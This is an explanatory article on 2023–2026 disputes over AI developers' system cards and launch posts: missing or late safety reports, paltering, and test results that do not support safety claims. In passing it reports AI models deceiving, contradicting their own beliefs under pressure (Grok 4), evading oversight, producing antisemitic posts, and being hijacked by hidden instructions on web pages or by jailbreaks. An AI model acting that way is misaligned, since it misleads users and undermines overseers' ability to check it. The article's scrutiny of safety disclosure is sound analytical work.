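# Disputes over misleading presentation in AI system cards and safety announcements, 2023 to 2026

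## System cards, launch posts and how an accurate statement can mislead

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, describing what the model can do, how the company tested it for danger, and which safeguards apply to it. Short ones are usually called model cards, an older term. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, journalists and watchdog groups repeatedly accused the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) of giving readers a false impression in these reports or the announcements that accompany them. In many of these disputes, critics objected to which result the company put first, what it compared that result with, or how far back in the report the bad news appeared, without claiming that the company had lied.

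A launch post is a developer's public announcement of a new model, usually a web page. A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangers it tests for and says what it will do once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

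### What a card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is typical of long system cards and runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, which Anthropic sells with strict safeguards to everyone as Fable and with looser ones to vetted customers as Mythos.

| Part of the card | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | 2–5 | Main findings in each area |
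| Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, versions tested, outside testers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy tests | 14–44 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from a misaligned model |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model as an agent, hidden malicious instructions |
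| Alignment | 90–138 | Deception, cheating on tasks, evading oversight |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Benchmark scores |
| Appendix | from 206 | Interview questions, blocked websites |

The card applies the framework in its section on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 and short of CB-2, a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, on a scale starting at 0. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the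 0.80 that Anthropic had set in advance as the notable level.

Some numbers in a system card describe a different version of the model from the one customers get. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training). For the weapons exercises, it generally gave participants an earlier version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and external evaluators such as the non-profit METR contributed some.

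Other companies use different formats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long web page with a dated change log, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews".

### From two pages to three hundred

The format began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record under nine headings, from intended use to ethical considerations. The main concern was systems that performed badly for some groups of people, so the paper recommended breaking down results by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. Its two example cards covered a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. The cards were meant for engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use them to seek a remedy.

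The short model card spread widely, and by early 2024 *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse some 32,000 of them. It is less clear that the cards reached their intended readers. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output. The template also fits general-purpose chatbots badly. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has no dedicated section for safety tests and risk assessments, and does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark and the exact prompting method. Developers filled the gap by writing longer cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long.

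Few customers will read 319 pages, so the launch post matters. In its post for that model, Anthropic gave alignment one short paragraph, describing the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to an earlier model's, and referred readers to the card for the rest. In its *GPT-6 Astra* post, OpenAI called Astra the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world and gave scores of 98%, 99% and 100% on three benchmarks. In the card, OpenAI also reported that it had become harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, an article for the trade site eWeek, judged that the safety disclosures contained the more consequential details. OpenAI had hardly hidden the detection problem, though, since it is the fifth of seven points in the card's opening overview.

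### What the companies had promised

Critics measure these documents against the companies' own promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quoted those promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, which Fortune published after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report would cover the company's safety tests, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The G7 group of rich democracies followed with a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023. Companies that accepted it agreed to report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and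 inappropriate use".

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, any signatory without a safety framework agreed to publish one explaining which risks it would find intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out and to explain outsiders' role in assessing the risks.

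These promises leave developers considerable discretion. The scope of the White House pledge depends on which models exceed the state of the art, and that of the Seoul text depends on which count as frontier models, roughly those at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Developers could withhold dangerous test results where publishing them would be irresponsible, and at Seoul the companies kept an exception for sensitive commercial information. All three promises were voluntary, though binding duties came later in laws such as California's SB 53. None requires an unwelcome result to appear in a particular part of a report, so a company can comply fully with all three and still mislead its readers.

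### Paltering

Psychologists use the term "paltering" for making true statements that the speaker knows will create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from the more familiar lies of commission, which means saying something false, and omission, which means staying silent while someone else holds a mistaken belief. In the paper's example, a manager who expects flat sales next year is asked about next year and replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

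The team ran two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants, according to Time magazine. In the most telling experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial use. Every buyer planned commercial use, and every seller had instructions to ask about it. Some buyers admitted the plan, and some falsely said they would build housing. The rest gave a true answer that did not address the question: "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

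| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price | Sellers who expected commercial use | Buyer's honesty, rated 1–7 once sellers knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6m | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5m | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2m | 3% | 2.3 |

The palter, an accurate but misleading statement, cost sellers about $7 million compared with telling the truth. The difference between the palter and the outright lie was not statistically significant on any of the three measures.

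Other researchers later accused one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in different papers. She denies this. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* page, where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data, three of the other four authors say she helped collect data only for a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. So the land experiment does not seem to depend on Gino's data.

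The experiment was small, though, and its setting was very different from that of a stranger reading a web page. The sellers had asked a direct question and had nowhere to look up the answer, whereas the reader of a launch post has usually asked nothing and can open the system card. In another of the experiments, people judged a palter less harshly when no question had prompted it. Still, in both settings, the truth of a sentence does very little by itself to protect people from being misled.

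### Falsehoods, mistakes and open secrets

A false statement is easier to deal with than an accurate but misleading one, because anyone with the underlying data can show that it is wrong. Some false statements are honest mistakes, which are common in long technical reports. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests, and it put a dated note beside the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview originally credited that model with a quotation that came from Claude Opus 4.6. The company removed the quotation the next day and said so in the changelog. A prompt, visible correction undoes most of the harm, though it does not prove good faith.

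A company can withhold information openly without misleading readers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Fable 5: its size, architecture, training data and training methods. Readers may object to these omissions, but if they know the information is missing, they have not come to believe anything false. Mitchell and colleagues expected such omissions and wrote that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques. Omissions mislead when readers don't notice them and assume that what was disclosed is complete.

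### The critic's argument

A complaint that an accurate statement misleads has five premises, and a critic needs all of them.

1. The statement is accurate.
2. Readers will infer something further from it.
3. What they infer is false, or nothing supports it.
4. The inference matters to a decision that somebody has to make.
5. The developer could easily have prevented it.

If all five hold, the presentation misleads and the developer is answerable for it, even though every word was true.

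In an invented example, a developer writes in its launch post that Model B refuses 98% of dangerous chemistry requests, up from 90% for Model A. Both figures come from a test in which the developer sent each model 500 requests, each as a single message. Page 140 of the system card reports a second test, in which a simulated user keeps pressing for ten messages. B kept refusing in 35 of 50 such conversations, and A in 40. A company with a homework app reads the post, replaces A with B, and switches off its own chemistry filter. A critic would argue that the company took B to be harder to persuade, that the longer test doesn't support this, and that adding "in single-message tests" to the post would have prevented the misunderstanding.

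The developer can first deny that the statement was accurate. Suppose a script had counted 35 blank answers as refusals, so that the true figure was 455 out of 500, or 91%. The complaint would then be about a mistake, which a correction would remedy.

The developer might instead deny that readers draw this inference. It could argue that people who buy AI models know a refusal score describes one test, and point out that the post linked to the card. Either side could easily check what readers infer by asking some buyers what they took the sentence to mean.

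A more technical reply questions whether the inference is false. If the two models were equally firm, a gap of five conversations in fifty would still appear by chance in roughly three comparisons out of ten, so nobody has shown that B is worse. This is correct but does not help the developer much, because the homework company believed that B was *better* under pressure, and the result is too noisy to show that either. The developer would need new evidence, such as a run of 1,000 long conversations in which B did better.

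If the developer runs its own chemistry filter in front of every copy of the model, and that filter stops these requests, the customer's inference may have made no difference, even if it led the customer to drop a second filter.

A launch post cannot include every caveat from a 200-page card and remain readable, but in the invented case three words would have been enough to prevent the misleading impression. OpenAI's Astra card shows that such warnings can be short. Beside scores from deliberately hard tests, OpenAI writes that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Where Astra attacked none of the decoy targets in a security test, OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. These warnings are in the card, however, and a launch post has less space and gives companies a stronger incentive to emphasise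 good news.

Rogers and colleagues include intent in their definition of paltering, since the palterer knows what the listener will conclude. The five premises don't include intent, so a critic who establishes all five has shown that a presentation misleads, but not that anyone paltered in that full sense. Critics can rarely show intent because they have only the published text, without the drafts or the messages between colleagues. They can't tell from that text whether someone left out a caveat on purpose, ran out of time, or worked on the post without having read page 140. The writers' own accounts may also be unreliable. In one of the experiments, people cast as the palterer rated the same words as more ethical than people cast as the target did. In another, a fifth of the buyers paltered even though the researchers had told them to answer honestly.

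## Models released with no safety report, or with a late one

In the simplest of these disputes, a company announces a model and that day publishes its capability results but nothing about its safety tests. The safety report comes weeks later or not at all.

| Model | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | early 2025 | Card some weeks later |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | late March 2025 | Six-page card three weeks later, longer report in late June |
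| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own, only a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Card dated 14 July |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card dated the same day |

A company can break a promise to publish a safety report without misleading anyone, for example if it openly admits that there isn't one. If a company sells a standard and a premium version of a model but publishes a card only for the standard version, it may have kept every pledge it made, yet a customer who reads the card and buys the premium version may wrongly believe that the company ran the same tests on it.

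When a developer says nothing about a missing report, the silence is harder to judge, because what people conclude from it depends on what they expected. People who have never heard of system cards won't notice that one is missing, while those who know that large developers usually publish them may assume that a report exists somewhere or that testers found nothing worth reporting.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

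Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without publishing a card, saying the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published it. Fortune reporters Nolan and Kahn also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models, but the company did not answer.

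Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came in mid-April and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston, an adviser to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He complained that it lacked key results, such as whether the model could be tricked into giving instructions for a biological weapon, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Bankston suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing when it released the model, and might still not have finished. Alternatively, he suggested, it might have finished but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all of its users.

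Google's statements suggest that it was following a policy. The company said that it had tested the model before release, and it called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". It described the model as a "preview", available with some limits through two Google products, and said that a detailed technical report would follow with the final version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its version of 9 May, states that the company publishes one technical report per model family and that the next would appear after the 2.5 series became generally available. Outsiders still could not rule out Bankston's other explanation, because "tested before release" could describe anything from an afternoon of automated checks to months of expert work.

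The risks to the public begin when the public can use a model, even if the model is labelled a preview. Google was by then also making the model widely available to American college students. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. There was some reason to wait, because a model in preview changes and a long report on the March version might have been out of date by June. But Google showed that a preview could have a card when it published a six-page one in April.

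The longer report came in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists their requests. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would have ruled out the defence that a model was only a preview. They also wanted it to publish safety results on a set timeline for every release, and to name the government agencies and independent testers involved, with the exact dates of their work.

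Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The public therefore learned in August the answer to a question Fortune had asked in April. Google gave no dates for the tests, so its reply doesn't show whether they ended early enough to inform the decision to launch.

Bankston had also worried that the phrase "once per model family" might mean no separate results for fine-tuned versions, which a developer has trained further for a job such as coding and which can behave quite differently from the original. This mostly hasn't happened. For example, Google DeepMind lists separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

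### "Frontier", "release" and "model"

OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. (A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers.) OpenAI did publish a safety report for o3 and o4-mini.

This argument has some merit, because if a company's stronger model has stayed below the danger level in tests, a weaker one probably would too. But o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, not all, so GPT-4.1 might still have been better at something that mattered. A model's ability also doesn't show how easily someone can talk it into misbehaving, so a developer has to test each model for that. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had found certain risks,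 though below the level at which OpenAI would have held it back. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

OpenAI has not always limited its system cards so narrowly. In 2026 it published one card for GPT-5.5 and a separate one, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, for the faster companion model.

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before it published the system card. Nolan and Kahn quote no explanation from the company. Two possible defences are weak. One is that the launch was not a "release" if it reached only some customers, and the other is that deep research did not count as a "model" if it was an existing model with a browser attached. A tool that reads web pages can encounter hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and tests of the model without a browser would not have covered that risk.

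### The same model with more computing

OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version that takes longer, costs more and does better on hard problems. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the card for o3, saying that the two used the same underlying model. *GPT-5*, the card for OpenAI's next major model, describes the Pro version as the ordinary model run with "parallel test time compute". Roughly, the model works on the same problem several times at once, and the system returns one answer.

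Repeated attempts can help a great deal. If a model solves a task one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A real system gains less, because its attempts tend to fail in the same places and it can't always recognise the right answer. A test that allows one attempt per problem could still badly understate the capability a Pro customer is buying.

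In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called the ordinary version's safety results "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5 Pro and repeated only the biology tests on Pro. It repeated those because the ordinary version was already close to the biology threshold that OpenAI calls High, and extra computing can raise scores.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, with one system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that the better of the two products had no published safety tests. ("SOTA" means state of the art, and "evals" means evaluations.) OpenAI had published Pro's scores on tests of ability. Pro beat the best models from Google and Anthropic on four of the five benchmarks the pair compared, though on one of those four the margin was a tenth of a percentage point.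 On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, it scored 89.3% against their 85.9% and 84.0%. Pro also cost twelve times as much as the ordinary version, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*.

The pair had found the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were surprisingly high, and when they looked for official safety results to compare them with, there were none for Pro. Their best guess was that the strongest model available for biology that could be used for medicine or weapons had no published safety tests for about two months, from December 2025 to February 2026.

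Readers corrected part of this in the comments under the post. One quoted OpenAI's statement about o3-pro and suggested that GPT-5.4 Pro, like o3-pro, was the documented model with an added step for picking the best answer. The authors then found that others had raised the issue in 2025. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had argued that if the company skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would hardly differ, it should "just say that". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had wanted the charts to include o3-pro's results.

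Mahajan and the co-author added a notice marked "IMPORTANT EDIT" near the top of their post, conceding that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that other people had noticed it, and that Pro was probably "just fancy scaffolding" around a model with a system card. They withdrew their claim that the safety community had largely ignored the problem and wrote that they should have looked harder. They still recommended that outsiders quickly test any major release that lacks a substantial card. They argued that OpenAI plainly regards Pro as more capable, since it charges far more for it, lists it separately for developers and describes it as more capable in the announcement.

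The concession weakens their position less than it might seem. The commenter took OpenAI's view to be that a model safe enough to release stays safe whatever anyone builds on top of it. That makes some sense, because a determined user could run the ordinary version many times and keep the best answer. But the argument holds only if OpenAI tested the ordinary version with that much effort, in which case the card also covers Pro. If testers gave the model one try at each problem, the card understates what both products can do.

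Other developers have handled this differently. Google published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for its slower, harder-thinking version of that model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that customers can run as one agent or as several working together, and it gives separate results for the two modes on some tests. The differences were small, and the group of agents mostly did worse. Users' jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, got harmful answers 2% of the time from the group and 1% of the time from the single agent. The group's stated confidence was also further from its real accuracy. However, xAI reported only the single agent's scores on tests of dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, where extra computing would matter most.

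### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing a system card and, unlike Google and OpenAI, gave no reason. At the launch, Musk said the model was smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. Within minutes he was calling it "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). During the hour-long demonstration, xAI did not mention that Grok had been posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler" the day before, though Musk had addressed that separately.

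Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, listed the companies that customarily publish such reports, including Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Both critics worked for competitors, and OpenAI had declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 only three months earlier. But anyone could check that the documentation was missing, and Willison (2025), a software developer who did not work for a rival lab, also noted the missing card.

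xAI did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. That meets the charge that xAI had tested nothing. It leaves Marks's other questions open: which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

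xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, xAI named Grok 4's expert-level biology as the "area of highest concern". On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, the version on xAI's website scored 71%, against 22% for human experts. On a test of honesty under pressure, the model contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions. xAI had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk to be low. If these were the tests that Hendrycks had in mind, the company already knew about the biology results when Musk was on stage.

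A card that arrives this late may also describe a safer product than the one people first used. xAI reported refusal rates for the versions "now available to our customers". Those versions relied heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions the company adds to every conversation. According to xAI, putting its refusal policy there greatly reduced harmful answers. But the company had changed Grok's prompts at least once since the launch, after finding that the model looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Readers can't tell from the card how well Grok 4 refused harmful requests in July.

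### What Google and xAI publish in late 2026

Google no longer waits until a preview ends to publish a model card. It released the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate safety report in the month of the model's release, and says the card contains more information than earlier ones. It also published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February 2026, while that model was still in preview. By November 2026, Google DeepMind listed cards for models ranging from Gemini 4 Argon to its robotics models. The list gives only the date of each card's latest update, so it doesn't show whether every card was available at launch.

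xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXAI, has been less consistent. Musk launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 as "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), meaning that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) carries a date six days later. SpaceXAI wrote in it that the card's main purpose was to detail what the model can do, although it also reported tests on hacking, biology and harmful requests.

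SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model launched. Five days later, according to its changelog, the company corrected the results of four tests, including those on self-harm and honesty.

On 21 September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) described the model as the strongest the company had tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. On SpaceXAI's own hacking benchmark, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky prompts. The post neither mentions nor links to a model card. SpaceXAI may have published one elsewhere, but customers who read only the announcement have to take the 3.3% figure on trust.

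### When a choice of words misleads

The strongest objection to these word choices is that companies use a word broadly when they sell a model and narrowly when they report on it. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 Pro as a better model than GPT-5.4 when pricing it, but treats the two as the same model when asked for Pro's safety tests. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet, but called it a preview when critics asked for its safety report.

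Nobody seriously disputes that the statements were accurate. Google did label the model a preview, and o3 did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

It is harder to show that readers drew a further conclusion. A developer can reply that anyone who looks for a card will see that it is missing. This is largely right for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, since reporters noticed within about two weeks. GPT-5.4 Pro's missing card was easier to overlook because a card with almost the same name came out alongside the model. Mahajan and the co-author had assumed that the three leading American labs would publish at least a card with every top model, and they were embarrassed at how long they took to notice that one was missing. They are only two readers, but they pay unusually close attention to safety tests.

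A customer might conclude that the published results also hold for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI could say that they roughly do, and it may be right. No outsider has shown that Pro is less safe. But a critic needs to show only that the conclusion lacks support, and OpenAI itself had tested GPT-5's Pro version separately where that version was near a threshold. For GPT-4.1, the tests on o3 give some support to the conclusion that the model lacked dangerous abilities, but none to the conclusion that it reliably refused harmful requests.

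Even Mahajan and a co-author, who are critics of GPT-5.4 Pro, think it "highly unlikely" that the model poses a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs filters on its products. They worry more that researchers who rely on published scores will underestimate what the best systems can do. The stakes were higher with Grok 4, because a business deciding in July 2025 whether to build on it would have wanted to know about its 43% result on the honesty test.

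When a model is released without its own safety report, the developer can quickly add a sentence to the announcement saying where the safety results are or that they will follow. Developers can fairly object to rushing the report itself, since a proper one takes weeks and a rushed one will contain errors, as the Grok 4.6 card did. OpenAI included such a sentence for o3-pro, telling readers which card to consult and why. For later Pro versions, the commenter who defended the company could find only documentation that implied the same thing. Google could have written in its March announcement that fuller safety results would follow the preview, instead of leaving a spokesperson to explain it to reporters in April.

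GPT-5.4 Pro therefore comes closest to meeting all five premises, though importance is its weakest point. Grok 4 was the worst lapse, because xAI left its customers uninformed for six weeks about a model with expert-level ability in biology, which is more serious than an ambiguous product name. But it is a poor example of misleading presentation, because anyone who looked for a card could tell that xAI had not published one.

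## Reports whose conclusions readers cannot check

A developer can publish a safety report on time and still leave readers unable to tell whether its reassuring conclusion is right. Sometimes the developer withholds details readers need, such as the score at which it would have judged the model dangerous. It can fix this by publishing the details or showing them to an outsider whom readers trust. In other cases, the developer publishes the details, but they don't support its conclusion. It then has to weaken the conclusion or run a better test, because more of the same results won't help.

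In these disputes, the company states its conclusion outright, so critics don't have to guess what readers will infer. The two sides mostly argue about whether the published evidence supports the conclusion.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, covered exam results and safety testing at length in its nearly 100 pages but left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

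Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI objected to OpenAI withholding GPT-4's training data, arguing that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it is likely to fail. The missing data also made GPT-4's exam results harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the model saw the questions during training. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tried GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. OpenAI had checked its exams for overlap with the training data and published the results, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check without the data.

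OpenAI had at least announced the omission, so readers knew what had been left out. It also said it planned to give further details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competitive and safety concerns against scientific openness.

### The biology tests of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Under its Preparedness Framework at the time, OpenAI rated a model Medium risk if it helped experts recreate a known biological threat, and High risk if it enabled someone with only basic training to create one. OpenAI had promised not to release a High-risk model until safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview Medium, writing in the system card that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

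In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti (2024) examined the evidence for that sentence. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI was developing a test in a real laboratory with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before finishing the test. In the meantime, it relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions as an early indication of laboratory skill.

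Righetti argued that a substitute test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. Similarly, failing a written driving test shows that someone isn't ready for the road, but passing it doesn't show that they can drive.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure | 57% | 73–75%, final version 81% | About 79% |
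| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Know-how that specialists rarely write down | 67% | 67–69% | Not given |
| Cloning Scenarios | Predict the result of a multi-step DNA experiment | 39% | 36–39% | About 60% |

The ranges cover near-final versions of o1-preview with and without the last safety training. The expert scores come from FutureHouse, which created two of the tests. OpenAI did not present these scores alongside its own results.

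The final model therefore did about as well on ProtocolQA as experts who could search the internet. OpenAI wrote that the version without safety training "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on the tacit-knowledge test, although the difference was only 2.4 percentage points. Without an expert score on this test, readers can't tell whether 69% is poor or excellent. Righetti pointed out that widely used tests of this kind contain faulty questions. On one of them, only 74% of questions had a clearly correct answer, so 69% might already be close to an expert's score.

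Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which experts clearly outperformed o1-preview, but it had only 33 questions. The model got 12 or 13 right, against about 20 for an expert. The experts also had specialised DNA software, which the model lacked. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such software a month later, it saw no clear improvement, which supports OpenAI's interpretation. However, FutureHouse designed the test to measure how well a model could help professional biologists with new research. A model might fail it and still be good at helping a beginner follow a known procedure.

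Other results in the same card also fit poorly with its conclusion. OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare answers to long questions about creating a biological threat. The experts preferred answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training to one of the best human answers 74% of the time when judging how easy a procedure would be to carry out in the laboratory. The model mostly failed to complete tasks such as ordering DNA online by itself, but that is weak evidence about how much it could help a beginner, who could place the order and ask the model for advice on everything else.

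Righetti claimed only that the published tests could not settle whether o1-preview was dangerous, perhaps even for OpenAI. The creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, commented under the post that similar tests give inconsistent results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Righetti had good reason to be cautious, because when tests give such different scores, matching the experts' score on one doesn't prove that a model can coach a beginner.

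The inference was nevertheless too strong. OpenAI's stated reason, that models cannot replace hands-on skill, is also irrelevant, because the High threshold concerned what a person could do with the model's help. OpenAI could have written that its tests did not yet show whether o1-preview would help a beginner in the laboratory, and that a better test was under way.

Righetti disclosed working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of the three tests. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the criticism possible, while other companies published much less.

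### The same complaint about three companies

By the following summer, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) had extended the complaint to the whole industry. It reviewed recent reports for AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors developers' safety practices, and found that the usual problem was that companies reported strong results and called the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

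OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, meaning too easy to be informative. OpenAI did not say what would have led it to conclude that o3 could already give novices meaningful help. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not say which tests it based this on. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic also reported results from a biology test it had earlier called too easy to rule out danger, without repeating that warning.

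Stein-Perlman's second complaint concerned elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A company that elicits poorly will report that its model is weaker than it is. The examples, which Stein-Perlman admitted were cherry-picked, are striking:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on AI research tasks, then at about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow for several attempts.
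- Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its own models on a set of research tasks where METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

A company can elicit a model's abilities poorly and still reach the right conclusion about its dangers. Stein-Perlman noted that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta was right about this, although its tests had not justified the conclusion.

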